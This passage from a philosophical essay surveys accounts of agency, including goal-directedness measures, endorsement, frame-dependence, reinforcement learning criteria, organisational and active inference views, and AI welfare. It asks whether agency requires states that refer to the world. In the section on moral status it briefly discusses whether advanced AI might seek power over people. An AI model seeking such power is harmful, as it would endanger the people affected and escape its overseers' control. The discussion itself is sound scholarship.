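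The system must also know about the change, a condition that is easy to overlook. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually change what they do when "suitably informed", and one can inform them in ordinary language. A language agent that reads an email about a change and then acts differently would seem to pass the test too, although its weights are frozen. A mouse that never found out that the cheese had moved would fail, however much it wanted the cheese. So although the test is based only on behaviour, systems that track changes in their environment are more likely to pass it, and some theorems suggest that a system that adapts well enough must have learned a model of its environment.

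### A scale instead of a verdict

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a number. The number measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They represent the goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value.

A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because systems can be more or less good at pursuing it. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. They then pick whichever of these policies, π′, best predicts the system's real policy π:

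MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(D) − log 1/n ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, each with n options, and the average E is over what the system really does. For a single choice between two options, where the system takes the better one with probability p, this becomes

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

A mouse that chooses its direction by tossing a coin scores 0. One that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that does so 90% of the time scores 0.37, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice. Ten choices by the 90% mouse score a total of 3.68, about the natural logarithm of 40, so the delivery robot's odds and its goal-directedness are the same quantity on different scales.

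The measure sensibly gives the same score when all the utilities are doubled, and it always gives zero for a goal the system can't affect. More surprisingly, a mouse that always avoids cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they think neither record is likely to be an accident.

They ran their main tests in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where wind sometimes pushes the system towards a cliff. The system's score fell as they made its moves more random, and it also fell when they made the goal easier. Measured against the goal it had been set, the best policy scored 37.8 with one goal square but only 21.4 with two, because more policies would then succeed by chance. When they let a neural network search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score hardly fell, from 34.3 to 32.1, because the system always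 headed for the nearest goal square and so looked as though its goal were that square in particular.

MEG leaves out part of Dennett's idea, because a goal only has to predict behaviour better than random guessing, not better than a simple mechanical rule. Suppose we treat the rock's size as its "decision" and the water flow as its target. If the rock's actual size is the only possible one that would stop the water, the rock gets the maximum score.

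False beliefs cause the opposite problem. Suppose a mouse always goes where it last saw the cheese, but someone moves the cheese to a random side every night. The mouse finds the cheese half the time, so its MEG score for getting cheese is zero, even though "it wants cheese and thinks the cheese is still there" predicts every move it makes. The score is zero because MEG calculates the value of each move from the real situation, not from what the mouse believes the situation to be. Orseau and colleagues' general framework allows an agent's model of its environment to be wrong, so a system can still be recognisably an agent even if its model is completely wrong.

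### Whose choice would you copy?

Abram Demski, who holds that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect, also has an account of agency that builds on the intentional stance. Suppose Alice and Bob both think a tossed coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and then Bob looks at it. Alice still can't see it, but if she learned that Bob was now 99% sure of heads, she would become 99% sure too. Demski calls this endorsement:

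P_Alice( X | "P_Bob(X) = p" ) = p

In words, if Alice learns that Bob gives X the probability p, she gives it the same probability.

The same idea also applies to choices. Suppose Alice learns which turns a taxi driver chose. She endorses his choices for the goal of reaching the airport if she would make the same turns if she wanted to get there. She need not actually want to go there. On Demski's account, to see the driver as an agent with that goal is to endorse his choices in this way. Belief is the special case in which the goal is accuracy, and in this case Demski speaks of meaning. Bob's "heads" means that the coin shows heads because Alice would adopt it as her own opinion if she wanted to be accurate.

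This makes the belief's connection to the world relevant again. Alice defers to Bob only because she thinks his belief depends on how the coin landed, and she would stop if she heard that he had looked at the wrong coin. But she doesn't care who keeps the belief accurate. She would trust an inventory file equally whether the shop's owner corrected it every night or the program corrected it with a camera.

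One reader objected that Alice could never recognise an agent weaker than herself. If she plays chess better than Bob, she won't copy his moves, yet he is obviously trying to win. Demski proposes judging Bob from the standpoint of an observer with less knowledge or less time to think, who would copy his moves. This seems right about chess, but it makes Bob's agency depend on which imaginary observer we choose.

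Another reader found a flaw in Demski's suggestion of ranking agents by whose choice Alice would follow after seeing both. Suppose Bob misreads the coin one time in four and Carol one time in a hundred, while Dan knows nothing about the coin but signals whenever Carol is wrong. Given Dan and Bob, Alice follows Bob, and given Bob and Carol, she follows Carol. But given Dan and Carol, she sometimes does the opposite of what Carol does, because Dan has signalled that Carol is wrong. The method therefore doesn't always rank Carol far above Dan, although it should.

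Alice must also know how to interpret Bob. Suppose a battery meter always reads ten points too high, and she knows it. She endorses the reading "84%" if it means 74%, but not if it means 84%, so she can't use endorsement to determine which it means. Demski can appeal to what some process optimised the meter to show, but then the meaning depends on the meter's history rather than on the observer's trust.

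### Is agency only in the eye of the beholder?

In all these accounts, the answer depends partly on the observer's prior probabilities, choice of variables or gaps in knowledge. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this is unavoidable. It takes agency to consist of four properties, and claims that deciding whether a system has any one of them requires an arbitrary commitment. The four commitments together make up a reference frame. One of the properties is individuality, which requires a boundary between the agent and its environment, and there are nearly always several plausible places to draw it. For the shop program, the boundary could enclose the scaffold, the language model alone, or both of them and the owner. Another property is being the source of one's own actions. A robot controlled by a joystick has this property if we draw the boundary around the robot and its operator,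 but not if we draw it around the robot alone.

Kenton and colleagues found the same thing in their own method. If someone leaves the cheese out of the causal model, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. They also analyse a common training arrangement in which one component, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. They regard two models of this arrangement as accurate, a detailed one with two agents and a coarser one with a single agent.

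*Agency in Physics* (2020) argues, more radically, that an "agent" is just whatever system someone treats as independent by ignoring its physical links to everything else. Physicists often write that an agent pushes a piston and compresses a gas, but wind pushing air down a mountainside compresses it too. That definition may well fit how the word is used in thermodynamics, but it isn't a good guide to Dennett's question, because attributing wants to the wind doesn't help anyone predict it.

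Answers that depend on a frame aren't arbitrary once the frame is fixed. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are facts. Physics also has a rule for converting one figure into the other. None of the accounts here has such a rule for agency, so two people who draw different boundaries around the shop program may have no way to compare their answers.

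List prefers to give up Dennett's definition and keep his method. If treating a system as an agent explains it well, that is evidence that it really is one, just as the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but the ability doesn't consist in having the licence. List uses this reading to argue that AI systems could have free will. In his view, a system has free will if we have good explanatory reasons to see it as an intentional agent that chooses between alternatives and whose beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. The hardware can be deterministic, because a description of the system in terms of beliefs and goals omits its exact physical state and so may leave more than one choice open.

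List's reply explains how an observer could be wrong, since she may have overlooked a better explanation. But if good predictions are only evidence of agency, agency must be something other than those predictions. List still has to say what it is, which means going beyond behaviour.

### Too many agents

Behavioural accounts can also seem far too generous about what counts as an agent. Orseau and colleagues say that one can describe every physical system as an agent, and that the question is how much sense it makes to do so. The accounts disagree even about whether a thermostat is an agent.

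| Account | Is a thermostat an agent? |
|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline, because both descriptions are about equally simple |
| Kenton and colleagues | No, unless we include the process that created it |
| MacDermott and colleagues | It would score high if the target is the room's temperature |
| Demski | Yes, for an observer who doesn't know the temperature and would copy its choices |
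| List | No, because a mechanical explanation does just as well |

(The entries for MacDermott and colleagues and for Demski apply their definitions to a case they don't discuss in these terms.)

List attributes full-blown choice and free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent is clearly the better explanation. He applies this rule to a simple chess computer. One can say that the computer prefers certain positions and chooses moves that lead to them, or that a fixed rule takes it from each position to the next. He admits in a footnote that the second description may not be a real alternative if one cannot state the fixed rule without mentioning what the computer maximises.

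By the same rule, an AI system would qualify if it were so complex that explaining it without beliefs and goals was "practically infeasible". But what is feasible depends on who is explaining the system. If researchers found a simple mechanical account of a language model next year, the model would presumably no longer count as a choosing agent, even though it had not changed. List could say that the old evidence had been misleading, but someone who accepts Dennett's definition as it stands would find this harder to say.

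### The alternatives on the list

The result of any such comparison depends on which hypotheses it includes. Orseau and colleagues moved their triangle towards the magenta balloon, but diverted it to the green one before it arrived. If an agent must keep a single goal, the device hypotheses are favoured by about a trillion to one. If agents may occasionally change their minds, the agent hypotheses are favoured by about 700 trillion to one for the same path. People do change their minds, which is a good reason to prefer the second calculation here. For an unfamiliar kind of machine, we may not know what agents of that kind are like.

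The difficulty remains even if we allow every hypothesis that a computer could express. With unlimited computing time, any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a fixed amount of code that works out what the agent would do, so the device description is never worse by more than that amount. If we penalise devices for long computations but don't penalise agents for planning, the comparison favours agents instead, and everything may look like one. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, but the size of that penalty is a matter of judgement.

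Whatever a system does, we can invent a utility function that its behaviour maximises. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring goal-directedness towards a chosen set of variables that leaves out the system's own actions. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. We have to choose something that the text affects, such as whether a customer gets her cans. We can also miss a system's goals, since it may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure, so a low score shows only that we lack evidence of goals.

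MacDermott and colleagues also concede that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different surroundings. They think that examining a network's internals could one day reveal which variables it pursues, and they hope to apply their measure to its hidden states. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) already sets a condition on a system's internal processing. It treats agency as a capacity to act and behaviour as the exercise of that capacity, so a program waiting all day for an order could be an agent without doing anything. To have agency, a system must transform what it receives in a way that can't be undone, and the transformation must be able to change over time. A thermostat with a fixed switching point fails the second requirement. The battery meter may meet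 both, because it merges two estimates into one and gives the voltage more weight the longer the count has run. But the condition is only necessary, so meeting it would not be enough to make the meter an agent.

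## What do accounts based on functional role or self-maintenance require?

Two systems can behave alike while working very differently inside, so many philosophers look for agency in internal states. On a functional account, a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what changes it, what it combines with and what it leads the system to do. On an organisational account, a system is an agent only if it produces and sustains itself and its activity succeeds or fails by standards that come from its need to do so. Neither account has to mention reference in its basic definition, although some versions rely on it.

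### The roles of belief and desire

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief were true. No single action reveals either state. If the shop program promises a customer six cans, it may want to sell cans and believe it has twelve, or it may want to annoy customers and believe the shelf is empty. Only its other behaviour, such as whether it reorders, can distinguish these explanations.

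Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts a more demanding account of belief from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. A believer must have states that carry information and are separate from what motivates it, and it must be able to combine these states with one another and with different goals. The states must also have some structure, such as parts that represent objects or properties, and must change in response to new evidence. A thermostat's strip fails because the same bend that registers warmth also switches off the heating. The line "12 cans in stock" does better because the program can use it to promise cans, place an order or report the stock's value to the owner.

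How much reference matters depends on what a state's functional role includes. Suppose an engineer connects a copy of the program to a simulated shop that sends it exactly the same emails and file contents as the real one. If the role covers only inputs, internal states and outputs, the copy has the same beliefs and desires as the original, even though the simulated shop has no cans. If the role also includes a state's relations to the shelf, the two programs differ. A functionalist can also use the role to explain why a state is a belief and a separate theory, such as Dretske's or Millikan's, to explain what the belief is about.

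### Learning from what one's outputs lead to

Dretske also gives an account of agency, on which an output is an action if the system learned to produce it in response to some internal state, partly because that state correlates with a feature of the environment. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that this would make an agent of AlexNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas comes to produce the answer "panda" because of that correlation. But AlexNet doesn't pursue anything, since its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

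Butlin contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a system receives rewards and its outputs affect its later inputs. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the method moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation.

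Suppose the shop program can either answer a customer at once from an old file or check the shelf first. Answering at once earns 2 points on average, because some of its promises go wrong. Checking earns nothing, but answering after a check earns 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate halfway. On the first morning the program checks and then answers. The value of checking stays at zero, and the value of answering after a check rises to 5. On the second morning it checks again, and the formula for checking gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of checking rises to 2.25. Checking now has a higher value than answering at once, although it has never earned a point.

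Butlin's criterion for agency is sensitivity to instrumental value. He requires an agent to produce some outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning. The process must be influenced by information about how the agent's outputs affect its later inputs, and it must have the function of promoting some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
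| Program that learned to play Atari games from the score | Yes | It learned which moves lead to high scores later |
| The same program after engineers stop its learning | Yes | Its moves still result from that learning |
| Planner that uses a model supplied by its programmer | No | It learns nothing |
| Program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally no | Its choices do not change the situation it faces next |
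| Network trained on labelled examples to copy an agent's moves | No | Its own training ignored where the moves lead |
| Language model trained only to predict text | No | Its predictions in training do not affect its later inputs |

The verdict on the copying network is the hardest of these to accept. Once engineers have frozen both systems, the network may make all the same moves as the agent it copies, and Butlin distinguishes them only by their histories. He considers a rival account that requires actions to come from reasoning at the time of acting, but replies that it could not distinguish the Atari player from AlexNet, since neither reasons much before each output.

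The conclusion about language models is about systems that only predict text. Butlin says a system that produces language could choose outputs for their later effects only if its outputs affected its inputs during training and it could evaluate whole sequences. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to train language models on multi-step tasks, where what a model writes changes what it reads next. This training seems to meet his conditions.

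This account does not directly require reference, and Butlin says his paper is not concerned with representations. The Atari player is an agent whether its states are about a ball, a patch of pixels or nothing. But the kind of learning he describes can produce reference maintenance, as when the shop program learns to check the shelf. The program learns this only if checking improves its results, which it would not if sales never varied.

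Reference plays a larger role when an agent acts for reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, attributes a form of acting for reasons to systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead. Dung quotes Butlin's explanation that such systems "represent and act on the basis of facts" that favour their actions. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and makes the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions the essential property of any agent. That would exclude the Atari player, which learns the value of each move without modelling its outcome. A model of outcomes has to be a model of something, so this definition makes it much harder to treat reference as optional.

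### One scale or several

Dung thinks disagreements over which systems are agents arise partly because agency has several dimensions. He proposes five and gives each system a profile instead of a single score.

| Dimension | What it takes | Work for reference |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Behaviour that one can usefully predict by attributing goals | Little |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and learning about the world | Little for starting, some for learning |
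| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a human go-between | None |
| Planning | Having learned that some steps pay off only later | Some, because long plans depend on conditions elsewhere |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons, with beliefs and the ability to reflect on them | A great deal |

(The last column draws inferences from Dung's definitions that he does not draw himself.)

Each dimension has higher and lower levels. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may do so from habit or because it values the food. Experimenters can test which by making the food unpleasant and seeing whether the rat stops pressing. If it does, its action depends on the value of the outcome, which Dung counts as a higher level of goal-directedness. He suggests that to reach the top of the intentionality scale, a system must have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject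 them. He regards this as enough for intentional agency but leaves open whether it is necessary.

Dung and Butlin disagree about language models that only predict text. Dung treats any system with minimal goal-directedness as an agent to some degree, and he thinks the best way to predict these models is to attribute to them the goal of predicting text accurately. They score zero on his autonomy scale because they run only when prompted, and zero on efficacy because somebody else must act on their text. A scaffold that starts the shop program every morning and lets it place orders raises both scores without changing the model. Dung's dimensions describe this difference well, but they don't settle whether the language model or the whole program is being scored.

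Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders propose less demanding criteria for agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), because they wanted to hold software accountable for harm without crediting it with a mind. Their agent is interactive (it and its environment act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an immediate outside cause) and adaptable (its experience can change the rules it follows). They apply these criteria relative to a level of abstraction, which is a choice of what to observe. Someone who watches only the radiators would call a heating controller adaptable if it learns when a family gets up. An engineer who reads the code would not, because at her level the controller follows a fixed rule for updating a table. None of the three criteria concerns what a state is about, so the controller would meet them equally well if its sensor were connected to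 the house next door.

### Why real goals also need to fit together

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that many accounts of AI agency overlook coherence. He begins with instrumentalists such as Dennett, who attribute goals to a system because doing so makes sense of its behaviour. This works only if the behaviour is coherent. If the shop program ordered cans every morning and cancelled them every afternoon, an observer who took its goal to be a full shelf would be wrong half the time. A definition of goals by patterns in behaviour therefore already includes some coherence.

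Realists about representation hold that internal states have content whether or not attributing it helps an observer. One state in a stock-ordering program could therefore have the content "keep the shelf full" and cause orders, while another has the content "spend nothing" and causes cancellations, even though the two conflict. So a realist definition of agency may apply to a system that keeps defeating its own efforts.

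In an April 2026 summary, Shea gives the example of wanting both food and status. He avoids gorging himself at a buffet because his friends would think less of him. To succeed at either goal over time, he has to weigh them against each other fairly consistently. To take an invented example, suppose he can gain 2 units of food by giving up 3 units of status, and soon afterwards can gain 2 units of status by giving up 3 units of food. If he accepts both offers, he loses a unit of each. If he always values a unit of food at w units of status, he accepts the first offer only if 2w is more than 3, and the second only if 3w is less than 2. No value of w meets both conditions, so any stable weight protects him from this loss.

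Calculating well at each moment would not help if the weight kept changing. Shea adds that more elaborate ways of choosing actions give a system more opportunities to undermine itself, as people often do. He therefore treats coherence as a matter of degree. A system becomes more of an agent as its mechanisms for keeping its goals consistent become more sophisticated, and engineers who want to build agents must design or train these mechanisms into them.

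Coherence and reference maintenance are different. The program that orders and cancels could have a perfect count of its cans, while a program with one steady goal could have a count that is months out of date. But coherence depends partly on reference, because the goals of filling the shelf and clearing it conflict only if they concern the same shelf. A mechanism that compared the two goals without tracking which shelf each was for would find false conflicts and miss real ones.

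### Agents that produce themselves

Shea's argument concerns how goals fit together and leaves open what makes them the system's own. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde offered an answer based on living things in *Defining Agency* (2009). They set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system, more than the environment, is the source of the interaction between them.
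- Normativity: the system's activity can succeed or fail by norms that arise from the system itself.

A bacterium shows how the conditions connect. Its membrane holds in the chemicals whose reactions build the membrane. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), which defends this approach to designing artificial agents, describes such a network as operationally closed: every process in it helps to sustain at least one other and depends on at least one other. The network is also precarious, because its processes break down without one another. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks. A living bacterium shows the asymmetry by swimming towards food and away from poison, whereas a dead one drifts. The bacterium must also be adaptive, which means changing its behaviour when its condition is heading towards the limit of what it can survive.

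A thermostat does not produce its strip, and a battery meter does not produce its circuits, so both fail the first condition. Their norms come from the people who want a warm room or a working laptop. An organisational account avoids attributing agency too freely, but it makes a metabolism, or something very like one, part of the definition. Dung thinks an account of agency shouldn't rule out artificial agents in advance. This account does not strictly rule them out, since engineers might someday build a machine that continually produces itself, but it excludes nearly everything they build now.

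### Regulation without representation

Bickhard also bases norms on self-maintenance, but he keeps representation as part of agency. Many others who start from life and action leave representation out. Salay (2021) traces the dispute to different starting points. On the mainstream view, thinking is thinking about things, so it requires representations. The anti-representationalists she describes take thinking to be behaviour meaningfully directed at a situation, so they see no separate stage at which something internal must represent the situation.

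One argument for dropping representation is that a system acting on an internal model has to work out which parts of the model are relevant now, and in an open-ended world almost any part might be. According to *The Problem of Meaning*, an organism avoids this search because it perceives its surroundings in terms of its needs. This may explain why a hungry animal notices food, but it does less to explain how a person remembers during a meeting that the last train leaves early on Sundays.

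The best-known argument uses a machine. A steam engine speeds up when its load falls, and James Watt's governor keeps the speed nearly steady. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compares two ways to do this. A computational governor would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction and adjust the steam valve. Watt's device has a spindle that the engine turns, with a weighted arm hinged on each side. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the valve. As it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. For a given engine speed, the arms move according to

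θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r θ′

Here θ is the angle between each arm and the spindle, and θ′ and θ″ are its rate of change and acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, n reflects the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of an arm, and r reflects friction. When the arms are steady, both rates are zero and the equation reduces to

cos θ = g / (l · (nω)²)

With arms 30 centimetres long, a spindle speed of 77 turns a minute gives an angle of 60 degrees, and 85 turns gives about 66. This match, which makes the angle seem to represent the speed, holds only when the speed is steady. While the speed changes, the arms lag behind, and the valve they move is already changing the speed again. Van Gelder concludes that the angle and the speed continuously affect each other, and he thinks the idea of representation is too crude to describe this relation.

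The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve responds to the angle as a guide to the speed. The lag is also weak evidence against representation, since a thermometer lags behind a rising fever. If the belt that drives the spindle slips, the arms drop, the valve opens wide, and the engine races. We can explain this accident well by saying that the arms wrongly indicated a low speed, although van Gelder could describe it as a change in how the parts affect one another.

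Even if Bechtel is right, the governor does not maintain reference. It stays in constant contact with the engine, and if that contact fails, it has no second signal to reveal the failure. The example therefore shows that a system can regulate something without maintaining reference to it, as long as the two stay connected. It doesn't show how a system could regulate its dealings with things it is not in contact with.

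Even bacteria seem to respond to things that are absent. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes how *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a loss of oxygen. If oxygen instead starts to rise with temperature, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response. This looks like a state that is about a future event and can be wrong about it. However, the correction happens over generations, not within the life of one bacterium.

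Anti-representationalists also differ in how much they reject. In *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, Raleigh distinguishes the weaker claim that psychological explanations need not ascribe content to processes inside the head from the stronger claim that ascribing it is a confusion. He criticises some arguments for the stronger claim and recommends the weaker one. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim can still describe some systems as maintaining reference while denying that every agent must maintain it.

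### Language models by the organisational standard

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to large language models. A model fails the individuality condition because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. A chatbot's weights, for example, are the same after a conversation as before. A model fails the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails the asymmetry condition because it is not the sustained source of its interaction with the environment. In a chat, the user usually starts the conversation and decides whether to continue it.

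Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a library that talks. They say it can take part in tasks that have a purpose, though it has no purpose of its own. They propose the word "midtended" for cases in which a person and a model work together so closely that the model helps form the person's intentions, whereas an ordinary tool only helps carry them out.

Some of their three failures are easier to repair than others. A scaffold can restart a model on a timer and let it act for days, which weakens the objection from asymmetry. It can also save notes, so the program's activity affects what it does later. The objection about norms is harder to meet. Suppose the shop program pays for its own computing time and stops running if it earns too little. Its actions then affect whether it keeps running, but it does not have to maintain its hardware, and its owner gave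 it the goal of earning. A defender of the program could answer that evolution gave animals the goal of staying alive. Organisational theorists reply that an animal's needs follow from how its body works now, whatever their origin.

One proposal makes the individuality condition easier to satisfy. Because physical self-production is difficult to engineer, *The Problem of Meaning* recommends building robots whose patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves, as a smoking habit does in a person. A software habit might have a similar form. Every evening the shop program writes a note to check the supplier's prices first, and every morning reading the note leads it to check the prices and schedule the same note for that evening. This pattern sustains itself and is precarious, since a single break in the chain would end it, but it's hard to say what would be good or bad for it apart from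 continuing. Its states could also keep it going perfectly while being about prices that are years out of date.

### Criteria from active inference

Some researchers hope to make these ideas precise with active inference, a theory from neuroscience. On this theory, an organism acts to keep itself in the states it expects to be in, and does so by minimising free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly its model fits what it senses.

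The mathematics of active inference may apply too widely. According to *The Problem of Meaning*, it can describe swinging pendulums and Watt governors as inferring hidden facts about whatever they interact with. The article calls this "mere" active inference and reserves "adaptive" active inference for systems that choose actions by the free energy they expect in the future, such as a simulated bacterium that learns to swim towards food. Critics object that the mathematics assumes symmetrical interactions, so it cannot express the asymmetry an agent needs, and that it ignores how a living thing is changed by its history. The article answers that it is too early to give up on combining the two approaches. Horibe and Suzuki warn more generally that an observer may attribute a model to a feedback system that does not implement one. They think artificial systems do form their own high-level variables,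 but to serve objectives that others assigned.

In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) use the theory to state three criteria for AI agency. An agent acts on its own beliefs and desires, its decisions follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and an observer can trace its actions to those internal states. Their formal version distinguishes the two directions of fit by treating beliefs as probabilities for hidden states of the world, and desires as probabilities that the system assigns in advance to the observations it prefers.

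They test the idea in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other. A simulated animal can go left, go right or first visit a cue that indicates where the cheese is. To measure its agency, they use empowerment, the greatest amount of information its actions could carry about the observations it anticipates:

Empowerment = max I(A; O)

A stands for the actions and O for the observations, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing actions. In a simplified version of the maze, suppose the animal has no idea where the cheese is. Each arm then offers an even chance of cheese or shock, so the animal's choice of left or right carries no information about what it will observe, and its empowerment is zero. After it reads a perfectly reliable cue, it expects cheese from one arm and a shock from the other, and its empowerment for that choice is one bit.

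Now suppose an experimenter secretly reverses the cue. The animal walks into the shock, but its empowerment before the move was still one bit, because the measure depends on what the animal anticipates. Wilson and colleagues say that having a model matters, whether or not the model is correct. This is reasonable for a single mistake, since agents can have false beliefs. But a system can then score highly without maintaining any connection between its model and the maze. An animal that goes on learning would revise its view of the cue after a few shocks, and someone who requires reference maintenance would want to measure that further ability.

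### Agency and moral status

Functional accounts also matter for ethics. An entity is a moral patient if it matters morally for its own sake, and most philosophers tie this to the capacity to feel. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that agency may be another basis for it. They see a realistic possibility that "robust agency" is enough for moral patienthood, that certain forms of planning, reasoning or choosing actions are enough for robust agency, and that some AI systems will have these within about a decade. They conclude that companies should start assessing their systems and preparing policies, but they don't claim that any system will be a moral patient.

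Shea interprets robust agency as requiring real internal representations on which the system performs suitable computations. If that is right, the argument's step from computation to agency fails for any system whose states lack reference. Such a system's planning would manipulate symbols that did not stand for outcomes, so the system would not be trying to achieve any outcome, and it is hard to see how it could have an interest in achieving one.

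Moderate doubts about reference don't defeat this argument, because it needs only a realistic possibility that the systems are moral patients. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that robust agency is enough for moral patienthood, and a 40% chance that near-future systems will have the right computations. If these are independent, the chance of both is 20%. If she also thinks there is an independent 50% chance that the systems' states have the necessary reference, the figure falls to 10%, which most people would still not ignore when the possible harm is great. To dismiss the argument, a critic would need to be nearly certain that the states refer to nothing.

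Dung gives reasons to think that having goals is not enough to make a system's interests matter morally. A system that wants nothing has no interests based on agency, but bacteria pursue goals in his minimal sense, and this doesn't show that their interests matter morally. The ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them, which belongs to his intentionality dimension, is a stronger candidate. Dung also considers whether advanced AI might seek power over people. He finds the other four dimensions clearly relevant to that question but is unsure about intentionality. Reference therefore seems to matter differently in the debates about moral status and power-seeking. A power-seeking system would need states that track the world well enough for its plans to work, but whether those states had their reference originally or borrowed it from users would make no difference to its victims.

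Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a more direct case for language agents. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants run on a language model. Each agent has a file that starts with a description of its occupation, relationships and goals. The agent adds its observations to the file in English, the language model picks out the important ones and draws general conclusions from them, and the agent makes a plan for each day. One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. That agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and built their answers into its plans.

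On Stalnaker's definition, this agent wants to hold a party because it is disposed to act in ways that would bring one about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say it also meets Fodor's stricter conditions. Fodor requires that beliefs be true or false and desires satisfied or unsatisfied, that both have causal powers, and that both largely follow the generalisations of everyday psychology. The English sentences in the agent's file can be true or false, and they affect what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that, on a popular theory of wellbeing, a life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied. On that theory, things can go well or badly for the agent even if it feels nothing. Both authors acknowledge that some theories rule this out, such as the view that desiring something requires a disposition to take pleasure in it.

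Reference matters most in the argument from Fodor's conditions. The sentences in the agent's file have at least derived reference, but so do the sentences in a novel. The agent's sentences also control its behaviour, which a novel's sentences don't do for a character, but control alone doesn't give the agent's sentences original reference. If Fodor's condition requires original reference, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need a further argument to show that the agent meets it.

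The argument from dispositions still has to specify what would satisfy the desire, even though it doesn't depend on the meanings of English words. A Valentine's Day party in the ordinary sense involves people, and there were none in Smallville. If the agent desired such a party, its desire went unsatisfied however well the plans went. If it desired a certain sequence of events in the simulation, it could get what it wanted. If its states referred to neither, nothing in the simulation could satisfy or frustrate them, so on this theory of wellbeing the party could not have been good or bad for the agent.

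## Can a system behave like an agent without tracking the world?

If competent behaviour always came with internal states that track the world, accounts of agency based on behaviour and accounts based on reference would pick out the same systems. We could test for either property and infer the other, and whether the party planner in Smallville refers to anything would matter less for deciding what counts as an agent. If a system can have one property without the other, some systems will be agents on one account but not the other, and we have to choose between them.

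### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that competence requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that model-making is compulsory for anyone who designs a controller, and for any brain that keeps its owner alive. They call the events in the controlled system S, the regulator's responses R, and the outcomes that the two jointly produce Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes,

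H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

as small as possible. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes vary.

Suppose the shop's shelf starts with twelve cans, and at the end of each week the program sees how many were sold and orders more. If it always orders the number sold, the shelf always returns to twelve and the entropy is zero. If it sometimes orders one can too many, the shelf sometimes holds thirteen and the entropy rises. Conant and Ashby prove in general that an optimal regulator never responds to the same event in ways that lead to different outcomes, because favouring one of those outcomes would lower the entropy. It may still vary its response in ways that don't affect the outcome, such as ordering nine loose cans or a tray of nine. The simplest optimal regulator drops this variation too, and it is a model of the system only in the sense that it follows a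 function h: S → R, which assigns one response to each event.

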